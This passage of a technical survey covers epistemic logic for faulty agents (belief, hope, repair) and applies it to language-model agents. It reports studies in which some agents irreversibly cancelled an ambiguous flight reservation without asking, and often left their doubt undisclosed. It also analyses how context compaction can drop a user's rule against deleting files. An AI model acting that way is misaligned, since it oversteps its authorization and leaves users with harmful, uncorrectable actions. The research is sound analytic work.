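Suppose R may be faulty in the six-run example. We add a run V in which S holds 1, the message is lost, and R falsely records a 0. R now has the same local state, (2, 0), at (D₀, 2) and (V, 2). Let p again be the fact that the bit is 0. Since p is false in V, R no longer knows p at (D₀, 2), although R is not faulty there and the message arrived.

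What R can still conclude is that p is true unless R itself is faulty. This is **belief** relative to one's own correctness:

B_i φ = K_i(correct_i ⇒ φ).

B_R p is true at (D₀, 2) because R is faulty at V and p holds at the other points that R considers possible. Moving the condition correct_i outside the knowledge operator, as in correct_i ⇒ K_i φ, would not help, because even a correct agent cannot rule out runs like V.

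A correct agent's beliefs are true. An agent that knows it is faulty believes everything, including contradictions, because correct_i is false at every point it considers possible. Fruzsa therefore also defines *credence*, which is belief held by an agent that does not know it is faulty.

**Hope** is weaker than belief:

H_i φ = correct_i ⇒ B_i φ.

For a correct agent, hope and belief coincide, and a faulty agent hopes everything. This fits specifications of fault-tolerant protocols, which make demands only on correct agents. Hope is less suitable as a basis for an agent's own decisions, because whether H_i φ is true may depend on whether i is correct, which i cannot know. B_i φ depends only on i's local state, so an agent always knows what it believes.

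### What a message tells its receiver

Now suppose that S may be faulty too. We add a run F in which S holds 1 but sends 0, and R receives it. R is correct at (F, 2) and has the same local state as at (D₀, 2), so B_R p is false at (D₀, 2). R does believe H_S p, which is true in all three runs because S is correct and holds 0 in A₀ and D₀, and is faulty in F. *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets 2024) treats hope as the content of a message from a sender that may be faulty. If j sends φ, the receiver i can conclude B_i H_j φ, meaning that if i is correct, then j is either faulty or believes φ.

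To get from H_j φ to φ, the receiver needs several senders. *If agent i believes H_j φ for f + 1 different agents j, then it believes φ.* At every point that i considers possible and at which i is correct, all f + 1 formulas H_j φ are true. At most f agents are faulty, so at least one of these senders is correct. That sender believes φ, and since it is correct, φ is true at that point. Hence B_i φ is true. In the example f is 1, so R would need a second sender with access to the same bit. Since messages take time, φ should also be a fact that remains true, such as that some event has occurred.

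The rule counts agents whose hopes i has learned about independently. If several reports reach i through the same relay, a fault there could have produced them all. Kuznets and colleagues prove that *a correct agent can hope that an event occurred only if a chain of messages leads from the event to the agent, and every agent in the chain was still correct when it passed the message on.* Suppose there is no such chain. We can then construct another run in which

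- faulty agents whose messages reach i send the same messages as before, but without any cause;
- agents that have a reliable chain to i behave as before;
- all other agents do nothing.

Agent i cannot distinguish the two runs. In the new run, the event never happens and i remains correct, unlike a brain in a vat. The event is therefore false at a point that is relevant to i's beliefs as well as its knowledge.

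There must be a reliable chain in every run that i considers possible and in which i is correct, not only in the actual run, because i cannot tell which agents are faulty. Different runs may need different chains.

Messages can also lead an agent to believe that another agent is faulty. Suppose i receives a message from j that j's protocol never allows. If i is correct, j really sent the message, so j is faulty. Agent i therefore believes that j is faulty, but it cannot know this because i itself may be faulty. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) studies how agents in asynchronous systems can acquire such beliefs about faults and events.

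### Axioms for hope

The first axiom system for hope, which Kuznets and colleagues already stated in 2019, treats correct_i as a special basic fact for each agent. It consists of the usual propositional part, the axioms K2, K4 and K5 and the rule R2 with H_i in place of K_i, and three axioms about correctness:

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| correct_i ⇒ (H_i φ ⇒ φ) | a correct agent hopes only truths |
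| ¬correct_i ⇒ H_i φ | a faulty agent hopes everything |
| H_i correct_i | every agent hopes that it is correct |

The system is complete for Kripke models in which the relation for H_i matches the truth value of correct_i. But it is not a *normal* modal logic. In a normal logic, a provable formula remains provable when any formula replaces a basic fact in it. Here H_i correct_i is provable, but replacing correct_i with p gives H_i p, which is not. General theorems and software for normal logics therefore do not apply directly.

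van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets, in *A New Hope*, removed the special facts in 2022 by defining correct_i as ¬H_i *false*. A faulty agent hopes for a contradiction and a correct one does not, so the definition gives the right answer. Besides K2 and R2, hope then needs only two axioms:

- H_i φ ⇒ H_i H_i φ;
- φ ⇒ H_i ¬H_i ¬φ.

This is the well-known normal logic KB4. The three correctness axioms follow from it. For the first, suppose H_i φ is true and φ is false. The two axioms give H_i H_i φ and H_i ¬H_i φ, which together imply H_i *false*, so i is faulty. The second holds because *false* implies every formula. The third, H_i ¬H_i *false*, follows from the second KB4 axiom by substituting *true* for φ.

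In an interpreted system, the relation for H_i connects two points when i cannot distinguish them and is correct at both. This relation is symmetric and transitive, but not reflexive, because a point where i is faulty is not related to any point, including itself. KB4 is sound and complete for Kripke models whose relations are symmetric and transitive. In the canonical model, the first axiom makes the relations transitive, as K4 does, and the second makes them symmetric.

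*A New Hope* also gives a joint logic of knowledge and hope. It adds two axioms to S5, namely H_i ¬H_i *false* and the definition of hope,

H_i φ ⇔ (¬H_i *false* ⇒ K_i(¬H_i *false* ⇒ φ)).

The KB4 axioms then follow from the properties of knowledge. The new step in the canonical model is to show that the hope relation connects two sets Γ and Δ if i is correct at both and cannot distinguish them. Suppose H_i φ is in Γ. By the definition of hope, K_i(correct_i ⇒ φ) is also in Γ, so correct_i ⇒ φ is in Δ. Since correct_i is in Δ, so is φ.

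Another completeness theorem covers common knowledge together with common hope. Common hope has the same infinite definition as common knowledge, with H_i in place of K_i. The theorem's proof uses atoms, so the logic is decidable. With an added axiom that at least n − f of the n agents are correct, the logic of individual knowledge and hope is complete for systems with at most f faults.

These theorems concern Kripke models without time. As before, constant runs turn such models into interpreted systems, but not into systems of the kind that Kuznets and colleagues describe, where every agent starts out correct and becomes faulty through particular events. Completeness therefore does not guarantee that the axioms prove everything true of actual byzantine runs. In particular, they do not prove the brain-in-a-vat results, which *A New Hope* adds as two axioms, where j is any agent other than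 i:

- ¬K_i correct_i;
- ¬correct_i ⇒ (¬K_i correct_j ∧ ¬K_i ¬correct_j).

These axioms imply that no agent ever knows whether another is correct. By the first axiom, i considers possible a point where i is faulty, and by the second, i does not know at that point whether j is correct. Since i knows the same things at all points it cannot distinguish, i does not know this at the present point either. The second axiom is too strong when f = 1, because an agent that detects its own fault can conclude that the others are correct. The paper recommends using only the first axiom in that case.

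Other researchers have reached KB4 independently. Goubault and colleagues proposed it for synchronous agents that can fail only by crashing, where a dead agent "knows" a contradiction. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) combines the KB4 axioms with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every formula. Its models may contain contradictory states, so an agent's information can be inconsistent without including every formula.

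*Declarative distributed algorithms as axiomatic theories in three-valued modal logic over semitopologies* (2025) represents byzantine behavior with a third truth value instead of the hope modality. A protocol is a set of axioms, and each model of the axioms is a run. Because of the third value, a specification does not have to repeat "for a correct participant" throughout.

### Hope over time

Applications usually need time as well. In the problem of the "firing rebels with relay", some agents observe a signal START and must decide whether to perform an action FIRE. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, state three requirements:

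- if sufficiently many agents observe START, every correct agent eventually fires;
- if a correct agent fires, some correct agent observed START;
- if a correct agent fires, every correct agent eventually does.

The last requirement resembles the version of the generals' problem in which one general's attack must eventually lead to the other's. In that version, the generals needed eventual common knowledge. Fruzsa shows that any solution for byzantine agents depends on the corresponding form of hope, common eventual hope. Rincon Galeana and Schmid determine which message chains the network must provide for a solution to be possible.

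Checking such protocols automatically takes a lot of computing resources. In byzantine systems, the local state of an agent that records everything it learns grows exponentially with time, according to *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025). For milder faults, an optimized record grows only quadratically.

### Repair and recovery

Under the definition of correct_i used so far, a faulty agent never becomes correct again. But critical systems often detect faulty components, repair them and restore their data. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) adds operators for this to the joint logic of knowledge and hope.

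An **update** consists of one formula φ_i for each agent i. It makes agent i correct at exactly the states where φ_i was true, and does not change the knowledge relations. The formula [φ₁, …, φ_n]ψ means that ψ is true after the update. To repair agent a without making it faulty anywhere, we can let φ_a be correct_a ∨ χ, where χ is true at the states where the repair takes place.

In one example, agents a and b each have local state 0 or 1 and know only their own state. Agent a is correct only when both states are 0. The table shows where a is correct before and after three different updates for a.

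| State of a | State of b | Before | Repair if b knows that a is faulty | Repair if a knows that it is faulty | Correct only where a knew that it was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | correct | correct | correct | faulty |
| 0 | 1 | faulty | correct | faulty | faulty |
| 1 | 0 | faulty | faulty | correct | correct |
| 1 | 1 | faulty | correct | correct | correct |

The last column describes a fail-safe policy, in which an agent that cannot tell whether it is faulty shuts itself down so that a later repair can restart it. The policy also shuts down a correct agent when both states are 0.

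Only some of these repairs are possible for byzantine agents. An agent can discover its own fault, but it can never know that another agent is faulty, so diagnosing others has to rely on belief. The rule of f + 1 senders also applies here, so if f + 1 agents believe that agent a is faulty, then a is faulty. Repairing a then leaves at most f − 1 faulty agents.

After repairing itself in state 1, agent a knows that it is correct, although by the brain-in-a-vat argument no byzantine agent can know this. This is possible in the model because the update is *public*, so every agent is certain which update took place. A byzantine agent could falsely record its own repair. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also define private updates, but these leave agents uncertain only about what happened to the others.

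The axioms for updates move them inward through a formula. Write [φ] for the whole update. The two main axioms are

- [φ]K_i ψ ⇔ K_i [φ]ψ;
- [φ]H_i ψ ⇔ (φ_i ⇒ K_i(φ_i ⇒ [φ]ψ)).

The right side of the second axiom is the definition of hope with φ_i in place of correct_i. An update disappears when it reaches a basic fact, because updates do not change basic facts. Every formula is therefore provably equivalent to one without updates, and completeness of the logic with updates follows from completeness of the joint logic.

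A repaired agent may still have false data, so another kind of update also changes basic facts, for example by erasing the record of a step that the agent took by mistake. The versions with private updates and with changes of fact also have complete axioms. None of these logics has temporal operators, so they describe only the result of a successful repair. Whether a given protocol achieves that result has to be proved separately, over runs.

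## Programs that act on knowledge, and AI agents

Repairing an agent makes sense only once somebody knows, or has good reason to believe, that it is faulty. Designers often state protocols in the form "if you know φ, do a", and a **knowledge-based program** consists of such instructions. Fagin and colleagues developed the idea to specify what agents should do before deciding how they will get the knowledge they need.

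The protocol for sending a bit over a lossy channel takes two lines:

- S: if you do not know that R knows the bit, send the bit;
- R: if you know the bit, and do not know that S knows that you know it, send an acknowledgement.

Neither line refers to clocks or to what the agents write down. On a lossy channel, the second line makes R send acknowledgments forever, as in the version without clocks described earlier.

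### Tests that depend on their own results

An ordinary program tests values that the agent can look up, but evaluating a test for knowledge also requires considering the other runs of the system. The program itself produces those runs, and they depend on the results of the tests. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) concedes that this looks circular, "but it is not viciously so".

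To avoid the circularity, we start with a candidate system ℛ and evaluate every test in it. Whether agent i knows φ depends only on i's local state, so each test becomes an ordinary test on that state. If the runs of the resulting program from the given initial states are exactly those in ℛ, then ℛ **represents** the knowledge-based program. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* treats this as a fixed-point equation, which may have no solution, one or many.

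Small examples show all of these cases. A variable x starts at 0. A single agent cannot see x and has no clock, so it has the same local state at every point. It therefore knows that x ≠ 1 exactly when x is never 1 in any run. At each tick it carries out one instruction whose test succeeds, and does nothing if no test succeeds.

| Program | Values that x can take |
|---|---|
| if you know x ≠ 1, set x to 1 | no consistent answer |
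| if you know x ≠ 1, set x to 3; if you know x ≠ 3, set x to 1 | either 0 and 3, or 0 and 1 |
| if you know x ≠ 1, set x to 3; if you know x ≠ 3, set x to 2; with no test, set x to 1 | 0, 1 and 2 |

The first program is contradictory, whether or not x is ever 1. If x is never 1, the agent knows this and sets x to 1. If x is sometimes 1, the agent does not know that x ≠ 1, so it leaves x at 0.

The second program comes from *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023), which adapts it from the book by Fagin and colleagues. If x is never 1, the agent may set it to 3. Since x is then sometimes 3, the second test fails, so x is indeed never 1. The same reasoning works with 1 and 3 exchanged.

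Knapp and colleagues obtain the third program by breaking this cycle. The last instruction has no test, so x can be 1. The agent therefore does not know that x ≠ 1, so x is never 3. The agent knows that x ≠ 3, so x can be 2.

### When exactly one system fits

*If agents always know the time, and the tests do not refer to the future, exactly one system represents the program.* The proof builds the system one time step at a time, starting from the given initial states. Suppose we have constructed all the runs up to time n. An agent who knows the time considers only points at time n possible, so the runs constructed so far determine what every agent knows at time n. This knowledge determines the agents' actions, which determine the possible global states at time n + 1.

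With a clock, the first program in the table works. At time 0 the agent knows that x is 0, so it sets x to 1. From then on it knows that x is no longer 0, so it does not repeat the assignment. In the second program, both tests succeed at time 0 and fail at time 1, so x can take the values 0, 1 and 3, a combination that was impossible without the clock.

Fagin and colleagues give a more general condition, which Knapp and colleagues call providing **epistemic witnesses**. Whenever an agent does not know a fact that the program tests, the fact must be false at some point that the agent cannot rule out and that is no later than the present. The bit-transmission program meets this condition without a clock. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Exactly one system fits the third program, even though the agent fails to know at time 0 that x ≠ 1 only because x may be 1 later.

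Knapp and colleagues propose a method that needs no witnesses from the past. It keeps two sets, the states that the program must be able to reach and the states that it might reach, and uses each to refine the other. The two sets become equal for the third program. They never do for the first two, so the method does not choose a meaning for the contradictory program or the ambiguous one.

*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) gives a trial-and-error method for turning a knowledge-based program into an ordinary one. The engineer replaces each knowledge test with a guessed condition on the agent's variables and generates the runs of the resulting program. A model checker then compares the condition with the knowledge test in those runs. If they disagree anywhere, the engineer revises the guess and tries again.

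### Preconditions must be known

Many programs contain no tests for knowledge, but Moses showed that knowledge constrains them anyway. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses 2016) gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses her. Its specification refers to her balance, not to what the machine knows. Still, a machine that paid her without knowing her balance would, in some other run, pay a customer who has no money.

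In a given system, ψ is a **necessary condition** for an action if ψ is true at every point where the agent performs the action. An action is **conscious** for agent i if i's local state determines whether i performs it. The term does not imply awareness, and it applies to every action of an agent that follows a deterministic program and moves at every tick.

**Knowledge of preconditions.** If ψ is a necessary condition for a conscious action of agent i, then so is K_i ψ.

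*Proof.* Suppose i performs the action at (r, n) but K_i ψ is false there. Then ψ is false at some point (r′, n′) ∼i (r, n). Agent i has the same local state at both points, so it also performs the action at (r′, n′), where ψ is false. So ψ is not a necessary condition.

The theorem holds however agents communicate and however long messages take, but the information an agent needs in order to know ψ depends on both. Suppose agents sit in a line, each with a number, and the first may print a number only if it is the largest. The first agent has 75, and its neighbor reports 100. If every agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received from further down, the first agent now knows that 100 is the largest. If agents report only their own numbers, a later message may report 150. Even after receiving every number in the line, the first agent does not know which is the largest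 if it cannot rule out that the line is longer.

Moses shows that if agents can act only together, any necessary condition ψ for one agent's action must be common knowledge when they act. Since the actions occur at the same points, ψ is necessary for all of them. By the theorem, K_i ψ is also necessary for every agent i, and so is K_j K_i ψ, and so on. This generalizes the result about the two generals, in which ψ was the attack itself. If the actions only have to occur in a fixed order, the third agent to act must know that the second knows that the first knew the condition for the first action, provided that the condition stays true and agents remember having acted.

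### A context window as a local state

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching files or sending messages. At each call, the model receives a single text called the **context**. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the context contains standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's messages, the model's earlier responses and the results of its tool calls.

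The model's context fits the definition of a local state well, because it contains everything, apart from the fixed weights, that can affect the model's next response. Files, databases and other people's intentions belong to the environment.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their actions are not conscious in Moses's sense. The theorem still holds if the system contains a run for every possible outcome of these random choices and ψ depends only on what has happened so far. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a file when its context is l, and ψ is false at some point with that context. Then in some run with the same past, the agent deletes the file at that point even though ψ is false.

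Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents in this situation. Citing Fagin and colleagues, they define an agent's evidence as the set of states that could have produced what it observed, so their condition for the evidence to settle a claim is the truth clause for knowledge. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations fit the name. The agent cannot undo a cancellation. The researchers varied what the search returned and measured how often agents cancelled without asking. They tested 36 earlier models and, separately, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

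| What the search returns | Earlier agents that act | Newest three models |
|---|---|---|
| the only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| the first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| the first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| the first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| both reservations | 20% | 0% |

In the second row, the search result looks as it would if there were only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent may look up is the same in two situations, the agent acts equally often in both before it asks its first question. This also holds for the newest models. In the fourth row, the context already rules out that only one reservation fits, but more than half of the earlier agents' runs end in a cancellation. The newest models opened the second record every time.

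The researchers' standard for acting is more permissive than Moses's theorem. An agent may act if it has seen that each claim behind the request holds, if the user has settled the claim when asked, or if the agent discloses its doubt while the action can still be undone. In the last case, the claim is a condition for letting the action stand, but not for acting. When 13 of the earlier agents were given a tool for undoing the action, they acted more often. Twelve of them acted when the search showed only a count, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the doubt in at most half of those runs.

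### When the context is cut

Models accept only a limited amount of text, so when an agent's context becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary, a step called **compaction**. Between compactions, text is only added to the end of the context, so the context contains all its earlier versions and the agent has perfect recall. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that after compaction, agents typically keep a full transcript in storage but no longer act on it.

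The following example applies the definitions and is not a published finding. An agent moves a database to a new server. Its context includes a step counter, so the agent knows the time. In run r the user begins by saying that the old files must stay. In run r′ the user gives the same task without this rule.

| Time | Context in r | Context in r′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | task, rule | task |
| 1 | task, rule, long log | task, long log |
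| 2 | summary of task and log | summary of task and log |

Let p be the fact that the user has given the rule. It is true throughout r and false throughout r′. The agent has the same local state at (r, 2) and (r′, 2) but reached it through different states, so it does not have perfect recall. Its local state at (r, 1) occurs nowhere else, and p is still true one step later, so K ○p is true at (r, 1). At (r, 2) the agent cannot rule out r′, so K p is false there, and ○K p is false at (r, 1). KT2 therefore fails. KT1 also fails, because at time 0 in r the agent knows that p will always be true, but at time 2 it does not know p. The S5 axioms still hold.

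Now suppose the agent may delete the old files only if the user did not forbid it. In r′ the agent knows at time 1 that deletion is allowed, but at time 2 it no longer knows this. Any action it takes based on the summary is one it could also take in r. By Moses's theorem, it must not delete the files until it asks the user or finds the rule again. Copying the rule into every new context would prevent the problem for p, but not for other facts that the summary omits. A transcript on disk is part of the environment until the agent reads it.

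Several 2026 papers study the loss itself. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a lossy summary must map some pairs of different histories to the same text, so a model that sees only the summary cannot tell them apart. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one rule in three is missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth. Yet for the two models with million-token contexts, task performance barely changed with the context length at which compaction began, so a benchmark that scores only the finished task would miss the lost rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) therefore introduces a test of whether such side constraints survive compaction and whether the agent still follows them.

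Tirmazi and colleagues prove how long a summary must be for an agent to answer a given set of later questions from it at a given error rate. The minimum equals a quantity already known from communication theory, the length of the shortest message that would let someone who has seen only the message answer those questions. They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, telling it that the only later questions would be whether an item was on the list. The answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did far better in the same space, so the agent's local state could have held much more knowledge than the summary preserved.

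### Specifications written in these logics

Recent work applies logics over runs to artificial agents mostly by proving things about specifications, not by testing language models.

Finkbeiner and Siber, whose decidability proof and hiring example appeared earlier, do not experiment with AI agents. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) applies similar ideas to a model of a Dutch auction. In one version bidders observe every action, and in another they see only an additional output that serves as the explanation. Finkbeiner and Siber assume agents with clocks and perfect recall. A proof that an agent will know why it was rejected could therefore fail for one that compacts its context, because the summary may omit the reason.

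Rong and Ding also present only theorems, and their motivation comes from law. Their logic can express that a borrower must pay interest each year until repaying the loan, or that someone with an offer for a phone has the power to create two obligations by accepting it. The logic has no knowledge operator, and whether two histories have separated does not depend on what any agent can tell. Expressing that an agent may act only if it knows its duty would require adding the knowledge operators K_i and the local states.

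In Alshammari and Bennis's *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents exchange logical formulas about a wireless network and update Kripke models of it. A specification might require all agents to regain accurate beliefs within a fixed number of steps after a disturbance and keep them for a minimum time. The paper proves that its specifications guarantee the intended time limits, and in simulations of sudden network failures its agents outperform the baselines. It uses "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, which is inconsistent with K3. Since the agents can be wrong, belief relative to an agent's own correctness, as in the study of malfunctioning agents, would fit better.

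Designs that put a language model inside such a framework remain largely proposals. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) comes closest to a knowledge-based program. In its design, a language model suggests actions, and a symbolic component checks them against a formal record before they take effect. Its theorems cover only a restricted formal language about agents that spread secrets by calling one another. In *Who Knows Who Knows?*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) outline an experiment in which several language-model agents would have to reach approximate common knowledge about a key and a door. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that agents should judge whether their evidence is ready before they act, but it does not present a system that does so.

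### Testing language models on nested knowledge

Epistemic logic also provides test questions for language models, and a program can compute the answers. In *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) generated puzzles with two or three people, some public announcements, and a question such as whether Alice can know that Bob knows his forehead is muddy. They computed the answers with a model checker for S5. Without examples in the prompt, language models with 70 million to 174 billion parameters did not consistently beat chance. In May 2023, GPT-4 solved 70% of a sample of 20 puzzles and GPT-3.5 solved 60%. Two researchers averaged 94% on a larger sample.

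Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked whether newer models reason about knowledge or recognize a familiar puzzle. Their 1,400 puzzles have ten agents each and use three classic settings, such as the muddy children, and four new ones, such as gymnasts who learn which others have reached the final. In the symmetric version, everyone sees everyone else, and a short formula gives the answer. In the asymmetric version, who sees whom is random. The announcement is always that at least eight of the ten agents have a given property, such as being muddy, and the question comes in round 3.

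For the asymmetric puzzles, the solver applies the definition of knowledge directly. It lists the 56 possible worlds (45 with eight, 10 with nine and one with ten). After each round, it deletes the worlds in which a different set of agents would have known their status. The table gives the models' scores, which combine accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases so that 1 is perfect.

| Model | Symmetric, classic | Symmetric, new | Asymmetric, classic | Asymmetric, new |
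|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story hardly affected scores as long as the puzzle's structure stayed familiar. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match known patterns more than they track what each agent knows. This is plausible, but the asymmetric puzzles also need a longer calculation, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations. The researchers excluded five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, from the main analysis because they scored near chance even on the symmetric muddy children puzzle. The prompt asked for the answer on the first line and the reasoning after it, which may have lowered the scores of models that work out a problem as they write. The four models in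 the table date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested whether models could settle on the same choice when they did not all know the same things, rather than having them answer questions. Most did best when they had equal knowledge. When their knowledge was unequal, they made the expected choice together only about 20–30% of the time, although one model came close to 100% in both conditions. Most did worst when they had to reason about what another agent did not know.

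### What ascribed knowledge leaves out

These results sharpen an old objection. In Gabay's puzzles, the prompt always determines whether the model's own forehead is muddy. An agent with this prompt as its local state knows the answer by the definition, yet GPT-5 often got it wrong. So the definition does not seem to describe what a model represents or can work out.

The best reply is that ascribed knowledge is an upper bound on what a program can reliably announce. Suppose a program reads only agent i's local state and sometimes announces φ. *If it never announces φ falsely, it announces φ only where K_i φ is true.* This is Moses's theorem with the announcement as the action. The result holds for a model of any size, however long it reasons. At (r, 2) in the example with the lost rule, even a better model could not reliably state what the user had said without looking beyond the summary.

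The bound also helps to locate the cause of a failure. If the search doesn't show the second reservation, the interface is at fault, because no agent could have done better without asking. The agent is at fault if the search shows a count of two, since the information is then in its context. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction and found a remedy for each kind of failure. On a customer-service benchmark, earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations when a lookup returned another customer with the same name first. A lookup that checked the street address brought task completion back near its earlier level. When the search did show the count, adding one instruction to act only within what the user's words authorize cut cancellations by the earlier agents from 54% to 9%.

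But the bound depends on the choice of runs. If the modeler leaves out runs that can occur, such as those with a second reservation, the agent appears to know more than it does. A different problem is that every agent knows any fact that is true in every run. If Paris is the capital of France throughout the system, even the simplest agent knows it. Asking whether training gave a model this knowledge requires a system that few modelers would want to describe, with runs in which the capital is a different city and training produced different weights, and with the weights included in the local state.

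The bound also concerns whether an agent is guaranteed to be right, not how likely it is to be right. An agent that finds one Sophia Silva may reasonably expect no other, and may cancel the correct flight nearly every time, without ever knowing that it is the correct one. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which K_i φ does not measure.

Finally, a score below the bound does not show what went wrong inside the model. When Zhao and colleagues asked the earlier agents directly, most could report that the search had counted two reservations. Yet in at least a quarter of their runs, most of the agents that could do so still cancelled the one they saw. The failure lay in how they used information they had and could state. Neither ascribing knowledge to the agents nor testing their reasoning about knowledge would have found it.
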